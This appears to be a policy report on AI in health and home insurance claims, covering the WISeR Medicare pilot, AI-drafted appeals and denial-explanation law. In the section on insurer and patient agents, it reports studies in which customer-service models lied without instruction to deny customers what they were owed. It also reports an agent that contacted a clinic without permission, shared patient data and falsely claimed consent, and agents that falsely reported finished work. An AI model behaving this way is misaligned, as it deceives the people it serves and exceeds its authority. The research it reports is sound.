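The strongest deterrent to wrong refusals is probably the threat of losing the contract, which could run until the end of 2031. CMS can also withhold payments. These powers would matter most if CMS audited enough refusals to find the wrong ones and acted on what it found. CMS could instead fine vendors. If it audited a random 5 percent of refusals, a fine of $9,400 for each wrong refusal it found would cancel the average gain of $470 in the table. Paying a flat fee for every decision would remove the reward for refusing, but would encourage vendors to approve doubtful requests without reading them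 closely.

Vendors don't always choose the option that earns the most fees. CMS requires them to exempt doctors who have made at least ten requests and had 90 percent approved, and lets them set a lower threshold. Virtix Health says in its *July WISeR Updates* that it exempted doctors with an average approval rate of 80 percent or higher. Virtix gives up possible fees from refusing those doctors' requests, but it also saves the cost of many reviews that would have ended in approval.

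### What the Texas approval rates measure

The most quoted result comes from a Washington Post analysis of Texas. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative, about 62 percent of requests there were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84 percent after a physician's review. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine also describes the second stage as human review.

CMS requires a clinician to review every case before a refusal, so the 62 percent is probably the share that the software approved, and the 84 percent is the share approved after clinicians had reviewed the rest. But the 62 percent could also be the share approved in the vendor's first formal decisions, with the rest of the 84 percent approved after doctors tried again. In that case, clinicians had first refused requests that were later approved, rather than approving requests that the software had not.

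On the first reading, the software passed 38 of every 100 requests to clinicians, who approved 22 (58 percent) and refused 16. If the software had been allowed to refuse those requests itself, most of its refusals would have been wrong by the clinicians' standard. It was more useful as a screen, since clinicians refused 42 percent of the requests it passed on, compared with 16 percent of all requests.

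The 58 percent approval rate also suggests that the clinicians used their own judgment. Reviewers who merely signed the software's decisions, as ProPublica's sources described at Cigna, wouldn't have approved more than half of the cases. The figure is better evidence about the software than the success rate of appeals against nH Predict's denials, because clinicians would have looked at every doubtful request, not just the few that patients appealed.

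Some of the remaining 16 refusals may have been wrong, because automation bias could have led clinicians to miss some of the software's mistakes. If the 22 approvals were four-fifths of the requests that deserved approval, then 5.5 requests were wrongly refused, or about a third of the final refusals.

On the second reading, clinicians had agreed to all 38 refusals before 22 were reversed. That would suggest their first review caught very few mistakes, unless many of the original requests lacked records that doctors sent later. It would also mean that 22 patients in every 100 had to wait through a second request for treatment that Medicare covered.

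The critics' comparison with Medicare Advantage, where plans approve about 92 percent of requests nationally, is less informative. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected doctors were overusing them, so one would expect a lower approval rate.

### Missing letters and long waits

CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot by June 2026, according to a letter to the agency published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for the vendors' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and any audits. Much of what is known about the pilot's early months comes from that lawsuit.

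*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first thousand or so pages of records that EFF obtained. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

The records also show that some vendors were unprepared. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Patients still faced delays. In March, Ohio doctors complained about waits of several weeks. One wrote, "We have patients calling our offices crying in pain," and another reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request.

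Letters that CMS sent to four of the vendors became public in October. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that on February 6, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter hadn't sent any decision letters by late February. CMS questioned Virtix about its pattern of denials and about letters that were blank or incomplete, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay over its missing online portal. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems that it said hadn't affected clinical reviews.

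In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. The survey was small, and the doctors who complained about Innovaccer on feedback forms weren't a random sample, so neither source can show how long a typical patient waited. But CMS's own letters confirm serious delays. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether any patients lost care they needed.

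The most recent figures are from Ohio, which Innovaccer presented in August in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). The company had logged 45,000 cases since May. It had dismissed about 22 percent without a medical review, for reasons such as the service being outside the pilot, and was waiting for records on about 15 percent. It said it was approving about 80 percent of cases, which must mean 80 percent of those it had decided. If the dismissed and waiting cases don't overlap, it had decided about 28,000 cases and refused roughly 5,700 of them. The slides don't give the number of refusals that doctors challenged.

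### Skin substitutes and the case for review

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to perform more. Yaver (2026) sets out this argument for review in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, though she thinks the pilot has gone badly. CMS adds that an unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, so refusing one can protect the patient as well as the budget. Doctors whose requests are approved also know before they operate that Medicare will pay, as long as they bill correctly.

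Skin substitutes are the most striking example of the spending that worries CMS. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) found that traditional Medicare's spending on them grew from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Government inspectors reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

But most of this growth came from higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't directly affect. The average price per service rose 820 percent, while use rose 84 percent. In January 2026, CMS separately began paying a flat $127.28 per square centimeter for most skin substitutes nationwide, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent. The lower price should also reduce vendors' fees for refusing skin substitutes, because CMS calculates benchmarks at current rates.

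Few patients affected by WISeR are likely to be getting skin substitutes. Of the 1.1 million people who received a WISeR service nationwide in 2024, 86 percent had treatment for orthopedic pain and 9 percent had skin substitutes. Medicare's spending on the other WISeR services combined had grown only 6.6 percent in five years, more slowly than its spending on outpatient and doctors' services overall. Many of the injections and implants among these other services could still be unnecessary, but the rapid growth in skin substitute spending isn't evidence of that.

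### Congress and the pilot's future

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that WISeR legally counts as a rule, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO also found that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors.

The decision let Democrats seek a repeal that a filibuster couldn't block. The Senate rejected it on July 16 in a 46–50 party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

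Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add a ban to its replacement. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

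If the pilot continues, CMS may add more states and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions, and says some would need much faster decisions.

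## AI-written appeals: policyholders with agents of their own

Most people who receive a denial never appeal it, partly because a good appeal letter can take hours to write. AI tools can now draft one in minutes, at little or no cost to the patient. If many more people used them, insurers could no longer count on most wrong denials going unchallenged.

### How Claimable and Counterforce Health work

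Claimable, which the British doctor Warris Bokhari started with two co-founders in 2023, charges $50 to write an appeal, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. If an insurer refuses to cover a patient's migraine drug, for example, Claimable first checks whether it handles that kind of denial. The patient then photographs the denial letter and answers questions about earlier treatments and why the doctor prescribed this one. Software extracts the relevant facts and searches for studies, policy terms and past appeals that support the case. The appeal letter describes how the denial has affected the patient, gives the medical evidence for the drug, and lists the plan rules and laws the insurer must follow.

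Claimable's chief AI officer explains that one set of AI models drafts the letter and another checks it for errors (Veigulis, in *Revealed*). No employee writes any of it, but the patient reviews the draft and can flag mistakes. Claimable sends the letter by fax and tracked mail, and asks for a decision within 72 hours if the case is urgent. It sometimes also writes to executives, politicians and journalists.

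To limit invented facts, Claimable restricts its software to a curated set of medical studies, insurance law, insurers' clinical policies and earlier appeals. This slows the service's expansion. It began with autoimmune diseases and migraine, and by April 2026 it covered 28 conditions and 90 treatments.

Counterforce Health does similar work for free, with money from the National Institutes of Health and the University of Pennsylvania. Patients upload the denial letter and their plan documents, and the software drafts an appeal. It also copies state insurance regulators on appeals so they can notice patterns of denials. If the insurer refuses again, Counterforce helps with an outside review and sometimes takes the story to legislators or the media, according to the HealthWell Foundation (2026).

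Joani Reisen had taken the drug Concerta for ADHD for more than a decade when her insurer stopped covering it and rejected two appeals. The AI tool Counterforce wrote an 11-page letter, which she sent to Pennsylvania's insurance regulator, and she won (iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025)). She may have won because of the letter, because it went to the regulator instead of the insurer, or both.

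### Success rates without a comparison group

Claimable reported that 80 percent of appeals succeeded in its pilot. Bokhari has also put the rate at over 85 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Claimable*, but by April 2026 the company was reporting about 75 percent. Counterforce claims 70 percent, according to *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, a page from CareYaya, its founder's other company. These figures all come from the companies themselves.

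Many people win appeals without AI, so the success rates reported for AI-written appeals are less impressive than they sound. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis which found that patients who appealed prior authorization denials by five large insurers in 2025 won about half the time, and nine times out of ten in some plans. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives success rates of about 35 percent for plans sold under the Affordable Care Act (ACA) and over 80 percent for Medicare Advantage. A 75 percent success rate would therefore be well above the usual rate for ACA plans but slightly below the rate for Medicare Advantage.

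The tools also handle a non-random sample of denials. Claimable chooses which conditions to support, and its customers care enough about the treatment to spend $50 and fill in a questionnaire. Suppose appeals over migraine drugs succeed 75 percent of the time however patients write them, and appeals over everything else succeed 45 percent of the time. A company that accepted only migraine cases would report a 75 percent success rate without improving any appeals.

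A trial could settle this fairly cheaply. Researchers could randomly give patients either an AI-written letter or a good standard template, then compare how often their appeals succeed. If the true success rates were 75 and 50 percent, about 60 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Even if the letters were no better than the template, the tools would still help people who otherwise wouldn't have appealed.

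### If patients appealed half of all denials

Patients appeal roughly 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials and win 80.7 percent of those appeals, so appeals currently overturn about 9 percent of all denials. If patients appealed 50 percent of denials and won at the same rate, appeals would overturn about 40 percent.

An insurer would still gain by wrongly refusing an expensive claim, but often not a small one, because it has to pay for handling each appeal. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it refused. If an appeal costs $200 to review, refusing such a claim saves about $99 on average at the current appeal rate. If patients appealed half the time, the insurer would lose about $20 on average and would do better to pay the claim. It would also do better to pay for some unnecessary tests, because it has to review appeals even when the denial was right.

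However, the reversal rate probably wouldn't stay at 80.7 percent. It could stay that high only if reviewers would overturn at least 40 percent of all denials on appeal. If people with strong cases already appeal more often, the extra appeals will be weaker. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 denials if patients appealed 500 of them, including every wrong one, and reviewers reversed only the wrong ones.

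| Denials that are wrong | Denials overturned | Reversal rate | Success rate of the additional appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 54% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

A falling reversal rate could therefore be a sign that appeals are working better, because policyholders would be appealing more of the wrongful denials. An insurer might instead cite it as proof that its denials had become more accurate.

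Some people who don't currently appeal have strong cases, though. Patients in households with incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, according to research cited in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026). Their lower appeal rate may reflect a lack of time or help more than the merits of their claims. Fewer appeals also don't always mean stronger ones. Patients in ACA plans appeal less than 1 percent of denials, yet they win less often than Medicare Advantage patients do.

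### Denying less, automating appeals or making them harder

Insurers could respond by denying fewer claims. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* reports that researchers think easier appeals could correct wrongful denials and discourage insurers from making them. But an insurer could also become more selective, for example by approving the 90 treatments Claimable supports and continuing to refuse others, and patients without a tool might then gain nothing.

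Hospitals already use AI to choose which denials to appeal, because many lack the staff to appeal every case. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can reward insurers for refusing to reverse denials. If an insurer has rejected nearly every appeal for a certain scan, the software will predict failure and the hospital will stop appealing, even if the denials are wrong. AI-written letters cost little to produce, which should weaken this effect by making it worthwhile to appeal cases with a lower chance of success.

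Insurers could also automate the review of appeals. If patients appealed half of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and each review took 30 minutes, insurers would need about 400 full-time reviewers, compared with about 90 at the current appeal rate. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects insurers to use AI. "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth," he said, according to *Why prior authorization could become an AI 'arms race'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Automatically approving well-documented appeals could help both sides, but automatic refusals would be riskier because the models in InsClaimBench sometimes interpreted new evidence correctly and still failed to change the payment.

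Insurers could also make appealing harder, perhaps by demanding more documents or a handwritten signature. Their customer service agents could also discourage appeals by lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in eight areas of customer service, including health insurance claims. The researchers first confirmed that a model knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to deny that the customer was owed it. Some models rarely lied unless instructed to, while others lied without instruction in several of the eight areas. In five areas, the most common lie was a made-up company policy. An insurer's agent that behaved this way could falsely tell a patient that the deadline for appeals had passed.

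Insurers may also pay for more treatments but pay less for each. Participants at an industry meeting held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute concluded that early use of AI for billing and prior authorization was raising medical spending and leading insurers to cut payment rates, according to TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts*. This is industry opinion, and it doesn't separate the effect of appeals from the effect of AI in billing.

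### When the caller is an agent

Some customers' agents call insurers as well as writing letters. Guardian Life's technology chief warned in October 2026 that this was already happening (Insurance Business, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, 2026). The following month, Guardian said it would use Sierra's AI agents for about a million dental benefit calls a year (Dina, *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, 2026), so some calls may soon be between two AI agents.

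The insurer has to know whether an agent really represents the patient, because a convincing caller could otherwise obtain medical records or redirect a payment. The agent's own assurance that it does is poor evidence. Vasudevan and colleagues tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent had to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers for a patient. Agents achieved everything required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those, including 164 in which they lacked a necessary permission.

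In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, which he had never authorized it to contact. It gave the clinic his date of birth and member number and said he had consented. An insurer could reduce this problem by having the patient confirm in the insurer's app what the agent may see and do, and on which claim.

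The patient can't fully rely on the agent's reports either. Of 717 final summaries in which agents clearly claimed the work was complete, 233 came from runs that had missed a required outcome. A patient who believed such a summary could miss the deadline for an appeal that the agent never filed. A tracking number or a receipt from the insurer would be safer to rely on.

But the agents did much better when the researchers gave them a verified sequence of steps. Two models followed every rule and reached every outcome in 30 and 44 percent of runs without the steps, and in 92 and 97 percent with them. Insurers that publish clear instructions for appeals would probably receive fewer misdirected and unauthorized requests.

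If many policyholders' agents call every day to check on claims, they could also tie up the phone lines that people without agents need. Long waits on hold discourage people from calling that often, but an agent can easily wait. An insurer could avoid most of these calls by letting authorized agents look up a claim's status online. Insurers have begun opening their sales channels to customers' agents, with conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). They have less commercial reason to do the same for appeals, because a shopping agent may bring in a premium, while an appeal usually costs the insurer money.

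An agent can also keep resubmitting a claim with different wording. If an insurer's system wrongly approves an invalid claim 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will be approved. Medicare's WISeR pilot lets doctors resubmit a refused request any number of times. Linking every attempt to one file would help the insurer see whether the evidence had changed or only the wording.

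It would do less to stop companies from learning across customers. A patient may appeal only once, but a company that writes thousands of appeals can learn which arguments each insurer accepts. Claimable says its AI looks for patterns in successful appeals. Much of what it learns may be legitimate, such as which clinical guideline an insurer requires. But the same method would also find phrases that sway the insurer's software without strengthening the claim, especially phrases about symptoms that nobody can check.

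### What research shows about the two sides adapting

The idea of an AI arms race between insurers and the people who bill them comes partly from an article that Mello and three Stanford colleagues published in Health Affairs in January 2026. They reviewed existing research and drew on their own ethical assessments of tools that Stanford's hospitals use to deal with insurers. Their evidence supports the claim that both sides are adopting AI, but they did not measure whether one side's tools changed the other's decisions. They also say there is little concrete evidence about how widely insurers and hospitals use these tools or how well they work.

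Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, offer a mathematical account of how the race might develop. Each agent partly corrects a real error and partly acts for other reasons, such as a habit learned in training. If those other actions are independent, they mostly cancel out across many agents. If they are correlated, adding agents won't remove them. With N agents, the variance of their average is

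(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one agent's other actions and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't.

The researchers measured this in simulated financial trading. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, and the more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could reduce it only to about 0.010. In a separate market simulation, adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when the traders had accurate information. When every trader received the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders.

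An appendix applies the model to medical billing. Hospitals' agents push bills up and insurers' agents push payments down, while each side learns from the other's behavior. If hospitals' agents learn to exploit an ambiguous billing rule, insurers' agents may learn to deny more claims, including honest ones. The appendix contains no billing experiment or data. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same effects arise outside finance.

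The model also fits billing imperfectly because it assumes that the uncorrected errors average zero. Hospitals have a steady incentive to use software that errs upward, and insurers to use software that errs downward. These biases could cancel out in total spending while individual patients are still treated badly. If one hospital receives $1,000 too much and another patient's insurer wrongly refuses to pay $1,000, both decisions are wrong even though average spending is correct.

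### Advocacy, exaggeration and invented evidence

A patient may lawfully present the strongest honest case. That includes choosing the most relevant studies, describing the hardship a denial has caused, and quoting a regulator's decision in a similar case. Unell's example is an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned such a decision, an AI tool can reuse the regulator's language in another patient's appeal. The owner of the flooded kitchen could have an agent quote the part of the plumber's note that says the hose burst. If the note says the hose had dripped for months, changing it to "burst" would be a lie.

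Claimable has signed deals with four drugmakers, which gain a sale when an appeal for one of their drugs succeeds, PYMNTS reported. The money from these deals gives Claimable a reason to concentrate on expensive branded treatments, including some for which a cheaper drug would work as well. Patients may well need the drugs they appeal for, and a letter can be accurate even when a drugmaker pays for it.

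The tools can also make false statements that nobody intended. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting kidney drugs. The reasoning was strong in 26, but one letter cited an irrelevant trial, two others had faulty references and six had wrong diagnosis codes. Several of the wrong codes were for more advanced kidney disease than the patient's test results showed. An insurer could mistake this for deliberate exaggeration, though the model may have misapplied the boundary between two stages. The study didn't measure whether insurers approved the requests.

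General chatbots can do much worse when asked for sources. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested them on intensive care for brain conditions and found that more than half of the citations contained an error and over a quarter referred to publications that don't exist. A tool that can cite only documents in its own library should avoid most invented studies. Counterforce's founder claims a hallucination rate of zero, according to CityView. Even if the company had checked 100 letters and found no invented facts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

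A curated library also can't correct what the patient says. If a patient misremembers having tried two cheaper drugs, the tool may build a persuasive argument on a false history, and a second AI that checks the citations won't catch the error. The insurer often can, because it may have paid for the patient's earlier prescriptions. It should ask the patient about any mismatch with its records before alleging fraud, since the patient could have paid cash or had another insurer at the time.

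## The duty to explain a denial: insurance and AI law in the United States, the EU and the UK

The owner of the flooded kitchen has to know why the insurer refused her claim before she can appeal. Suppose an AI agent read the plumber's note, concluded that the hose had dripped for months, and recommended a refusal under the exclusion for slow leaks, and an employee approved the refusal. How much the insurer must tell her depends on whether she lives in California, an EU country or Britain. Regulators can usually demand more information than she can.

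An "explanation" of a denial can mean several things. It can be the contractual reason, which applies the policy to the facts. For example, the policy excludes slow leaks, and the plumber wrote that a hose had dripped since spring. It can be a log of which documents the agent opened, what it took from them and who approved the result. It can also be an account of which inputs actually changed the model's answer, which might include the plumber's note, the age of the house or the way the owner wrote.

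An insurer can have one of these without the others. A log can show that the agent opened the plumber's note, but not that the note affected the decision. The contractual reason can be correct even if the model recommended refusal because of the owner's writing style.

### What an American insurer has to write

State law governs home insurance claims in the United States. Most states have an unfair-claims law modeled on an act drafted by the NAIC, the state regulators' association. The model act requires insurers to promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation when they deny a claim. California's statute requires the explanation to refer to the policy and to the facts or the law. The state's regulations require insurers to deny claims in writing, list every reason with its factual and legal grounds, and tell claimants they can ask the state insurance department to review the denial.

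A letter saying "our system could not validate your loss" would fail these requirements, because it cites no policy term or fact. The duty is the same whether a person or an agent made the decision. But the rules don't require the insurer to mention the agent, so the owner could receive a lawful letter and never learn that software had processed her file.

The requirement to list every basis is useful when an agent gets the payment right for the wrong reason, as models often did in InsClaimBench. If the policy had lapsed and the hose had also dripped, the denial letter should cite both reasons.

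California also requires claim files detailed enough for the state to reconstruct what happened and when. An insurer that uses an agent should probably save the agent's instructions, the model version, the documents the agent read and its output. Rerunning the claim later is a poor substitute, since the model may give a different result or the vendor may have replaced it.

The California Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that policyholders can't sue under the state's unfair-claims statute, so the owner would have to complain to the regulator or sue for breach of contract or bad faith. Under the NAIC's model act, a bad explanation becomes a violation if the insurer knowingly disregards the law or gives bad explanations often enough to show a general business practice. An agent that puts the same faulty reason in thousands of letters would make such a practice easier to prove.

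Federal rules for employer health plans go further. The plan must give the specific reason for a denial and the plan provision behind it, and must describe any additional material the patient would need to supply and why. This description helps a patient whose doctor forgot to attach a test result, but a dishonest claimant can also use it to learn what to forge.

A lawsuit can uncover more about a denial than the denial letter does. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), two insurance lawyers discuss the order for UnitedHealth to hand over records about nH Predict. They expect courts to protect source code and technical data, but not documents about how an insurer supervises and uses its AI. On that view, a plaintiff can obtain the record of the steps taken, but evidence of why the model produced its result may stay secret. The lawyers advise insurers to make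 sure that what their policies promise about human involvement matches what happens in practice.

### What American regulators ask to see

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, according to *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023). The bulletin takes effect only in states that issue it, and about half had done so by 2025. It states that existing laws, including the unfair-claims laws, apply to decisions made with AI. It also calls for insurers to have a written program for governing AI, with procedures for telling consumers that they use it and giving them an "appropriate" level of information, which insurers largely determine for themselves.

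The NAIC then wrote a questionnaire that state examiners can use to check what insurers are doing with AI. It changed the questionnaire's name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because the old name had caused confusion about its purpose. The supplement isn't a certification, a rating or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains.

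Twelve states began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire, according to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), which includes a draft from late August. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned that some states could require insurers to participate.

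The August draft asks insurers to count the AI models that directly affect consumers, with a separate column for generative and agentic ones, and its definition covers claim denials and settlements. For these systems, insurers have to say whether a person is involved, how they find and fix errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. The draft also asks how insurers make a model's recommendations explainable, whether they track complaints about AI, and how they check high-risk models against the unfair-claims laws.

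The draft's definition covers systems that make a decision or suggest one to a person, but a system that only provides information is classified as "support." An agent that summarizes the kitchen claim without recommending anything might therefore not be covered, even if it left out the plumber's correction and the employee relied on the summary. The draft also has no question about the share of denials that reviewers or appeals overturned. Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, and their answers are confidential, so the owner won't see them.

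The best reason for a detailed questionnaire may be that insurers have been writing so little down. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told the working group in August that the most consistent answer he hears about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hadn't seen much documentation. He suggested that insurers should be able to produce an example of a person challenging or changing an AI result, and that they should log an agent's actions so they can reconstruct them.

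The working group aimed to finalize the supplement at the NAIC's national meeting in Dallas, which the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting Tentative Agenda* (2026) scheduled for November 14–17. According to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, each state can choose whether to use the supplement even if the NAIC adopts it, and the pilot's results will help determine whether the NAIC needs to write a model law.

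State regulators disagree about whether to go further. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said moving forward now "may be premature" and that the bulletin and the questionnaire put regulators in a good position to learn what insurers are doing. Since November 2023, Colorado has had binding rules for life insurers that use outside consumer data. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

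### Whether Washington can override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Six months later Congress had stalled and states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, as Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*.

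The duty to explain a denied claim is better protected from federal override than most state AI rules. The state unfair-claims laws that impose it don't mention AI, so a federal law aimed at AI regulation might not affect them. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal law also generally doesn't override a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Congress would have to write such a law deliberately, and state rules written specifically for insurers' AI would be more exposed to it than the ordinary duty to give reasons.

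### The EU AI Act mostly leaves claims out

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of "high-risk" uses. For insurance, the list covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Home insurance isn't on the list, so these duties don't apply to the kitchen claim.

The Act's list is less clear about health claims, but the better reading is that it doesn't cover an ordinary claims agent. Although an agent arguably assesses risk when it estimates the chance of fraud or the likely cost of a patient's care, the list pairs risk assessment with pricing, and the Act's preamble warns of financial exclusion and discrimination. This suggests that lawmakers were thinking about who can get insurance and at what price. A fraud score from a health claim would probably be covered if it also raised the patient's next premium.

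Two other entries could cover some claims systems. One covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to decide who gets essential benefits, including healthcare. This could apply to a public health insurer that uses AI to refuse treatment. The other covers emotion recognition, so a system that analyzes claimants' videos for signs of nervousness could be high-risk in any line of insurance.

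The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date for systems on this list to December 2, 2027. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision applies only to systems on the list, so it won't help the kitchen owner even then. She does benefit from a rule that took effect in August 2026, which requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. The rule doesn't require anyone to tell her that an agent is reading her file in the background.

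In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It tells national supervisors what to expect of insurers under existing insurance law. Insurers should keep records and be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, in plain language for customers and in the technical detail that supervisors may need. If an insurer can't fully explain a model, EIOPA accepts other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. The guidance is sensible, but it creates no new right for customers.

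In the EU, whether an insurer must give the contractual reason for a denial depends mainly on national law. EU law requires a reasoned offer or reply within three months when an accident victim claims against another driver's insurer, but no equivalent EU rule covers a homeowner's claim for damage from a burst hose.

### What the GDPR adds

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives the kitchen owner more protection. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and losing $7,000 would probably qualify. An insurer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, or on certain other grounds, but must let the owner obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

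A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an insurer to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal. In that case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have had to explain the result, since the agency would say it hadn't decided and the bank wouldn't know how the agency calculated the score.

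The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that sells fraud scores to insurers. If employees refused nearly every claim that scored above 0.8, the score would in practice have determined the outcome. If they investigated high-scoring claims and paid half of them, the vendor could argue much more convincingly that it had not. The ruling doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so insurers need to know how often their staff disagree with the score.

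An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so a formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person can see.

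For the kitchen owner, this could mean learning that the agent would have recommended payment if the plumber's note had said "burst." That explanation goes beyond a contractual reason because it describes how the system behaves, which the insurer may not know.

### The British rules

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, give policyholders reasonable guidance and information about progress, and not reject claims unreasonably. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by communicating in a way they can understand. The FCA applies these general rules to AI instead of writing separate ones.

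Unlike California's rules, the FCA's claims rules don't list what a denial letter must contain. The duty to explain is firmer if the owner complains. The insurer then normally has eight weeks to send a final response, and must give reasons if it rejects the complaint. She can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable on the evidence, so an insurer that can say only that its model flagged the claim should expect to lose.

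The UK relaxed its law on automated decisions in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Insurers can now make significant decisions automatically in most cases, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

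The Act also says that a decision is solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement, so an insurer should not be able to rely on a signature alone. A 1.2-second approval like those alleged at Cigna would be hard to call meaningful involvement. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Britain left the EU, so British courts can consider them but don't have to follow them.

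In the UK and the EU, the owner can also ask the insurer for a copy of her personal data, which it must normally provide within a month. The copy could include the agent's notes about her and any fraud score, though the insurer can withhold some material. She doesn't have to sue to get it, unlike the patients who had to go to court for UnitedHealth's records.

### When the stated reason didn't drive the answer

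An insurer might try to meet all these duties by asking the agent why it refused the claim. The agent would write a fluent answer, but researchers have found that such answers can omit what influenced the model.

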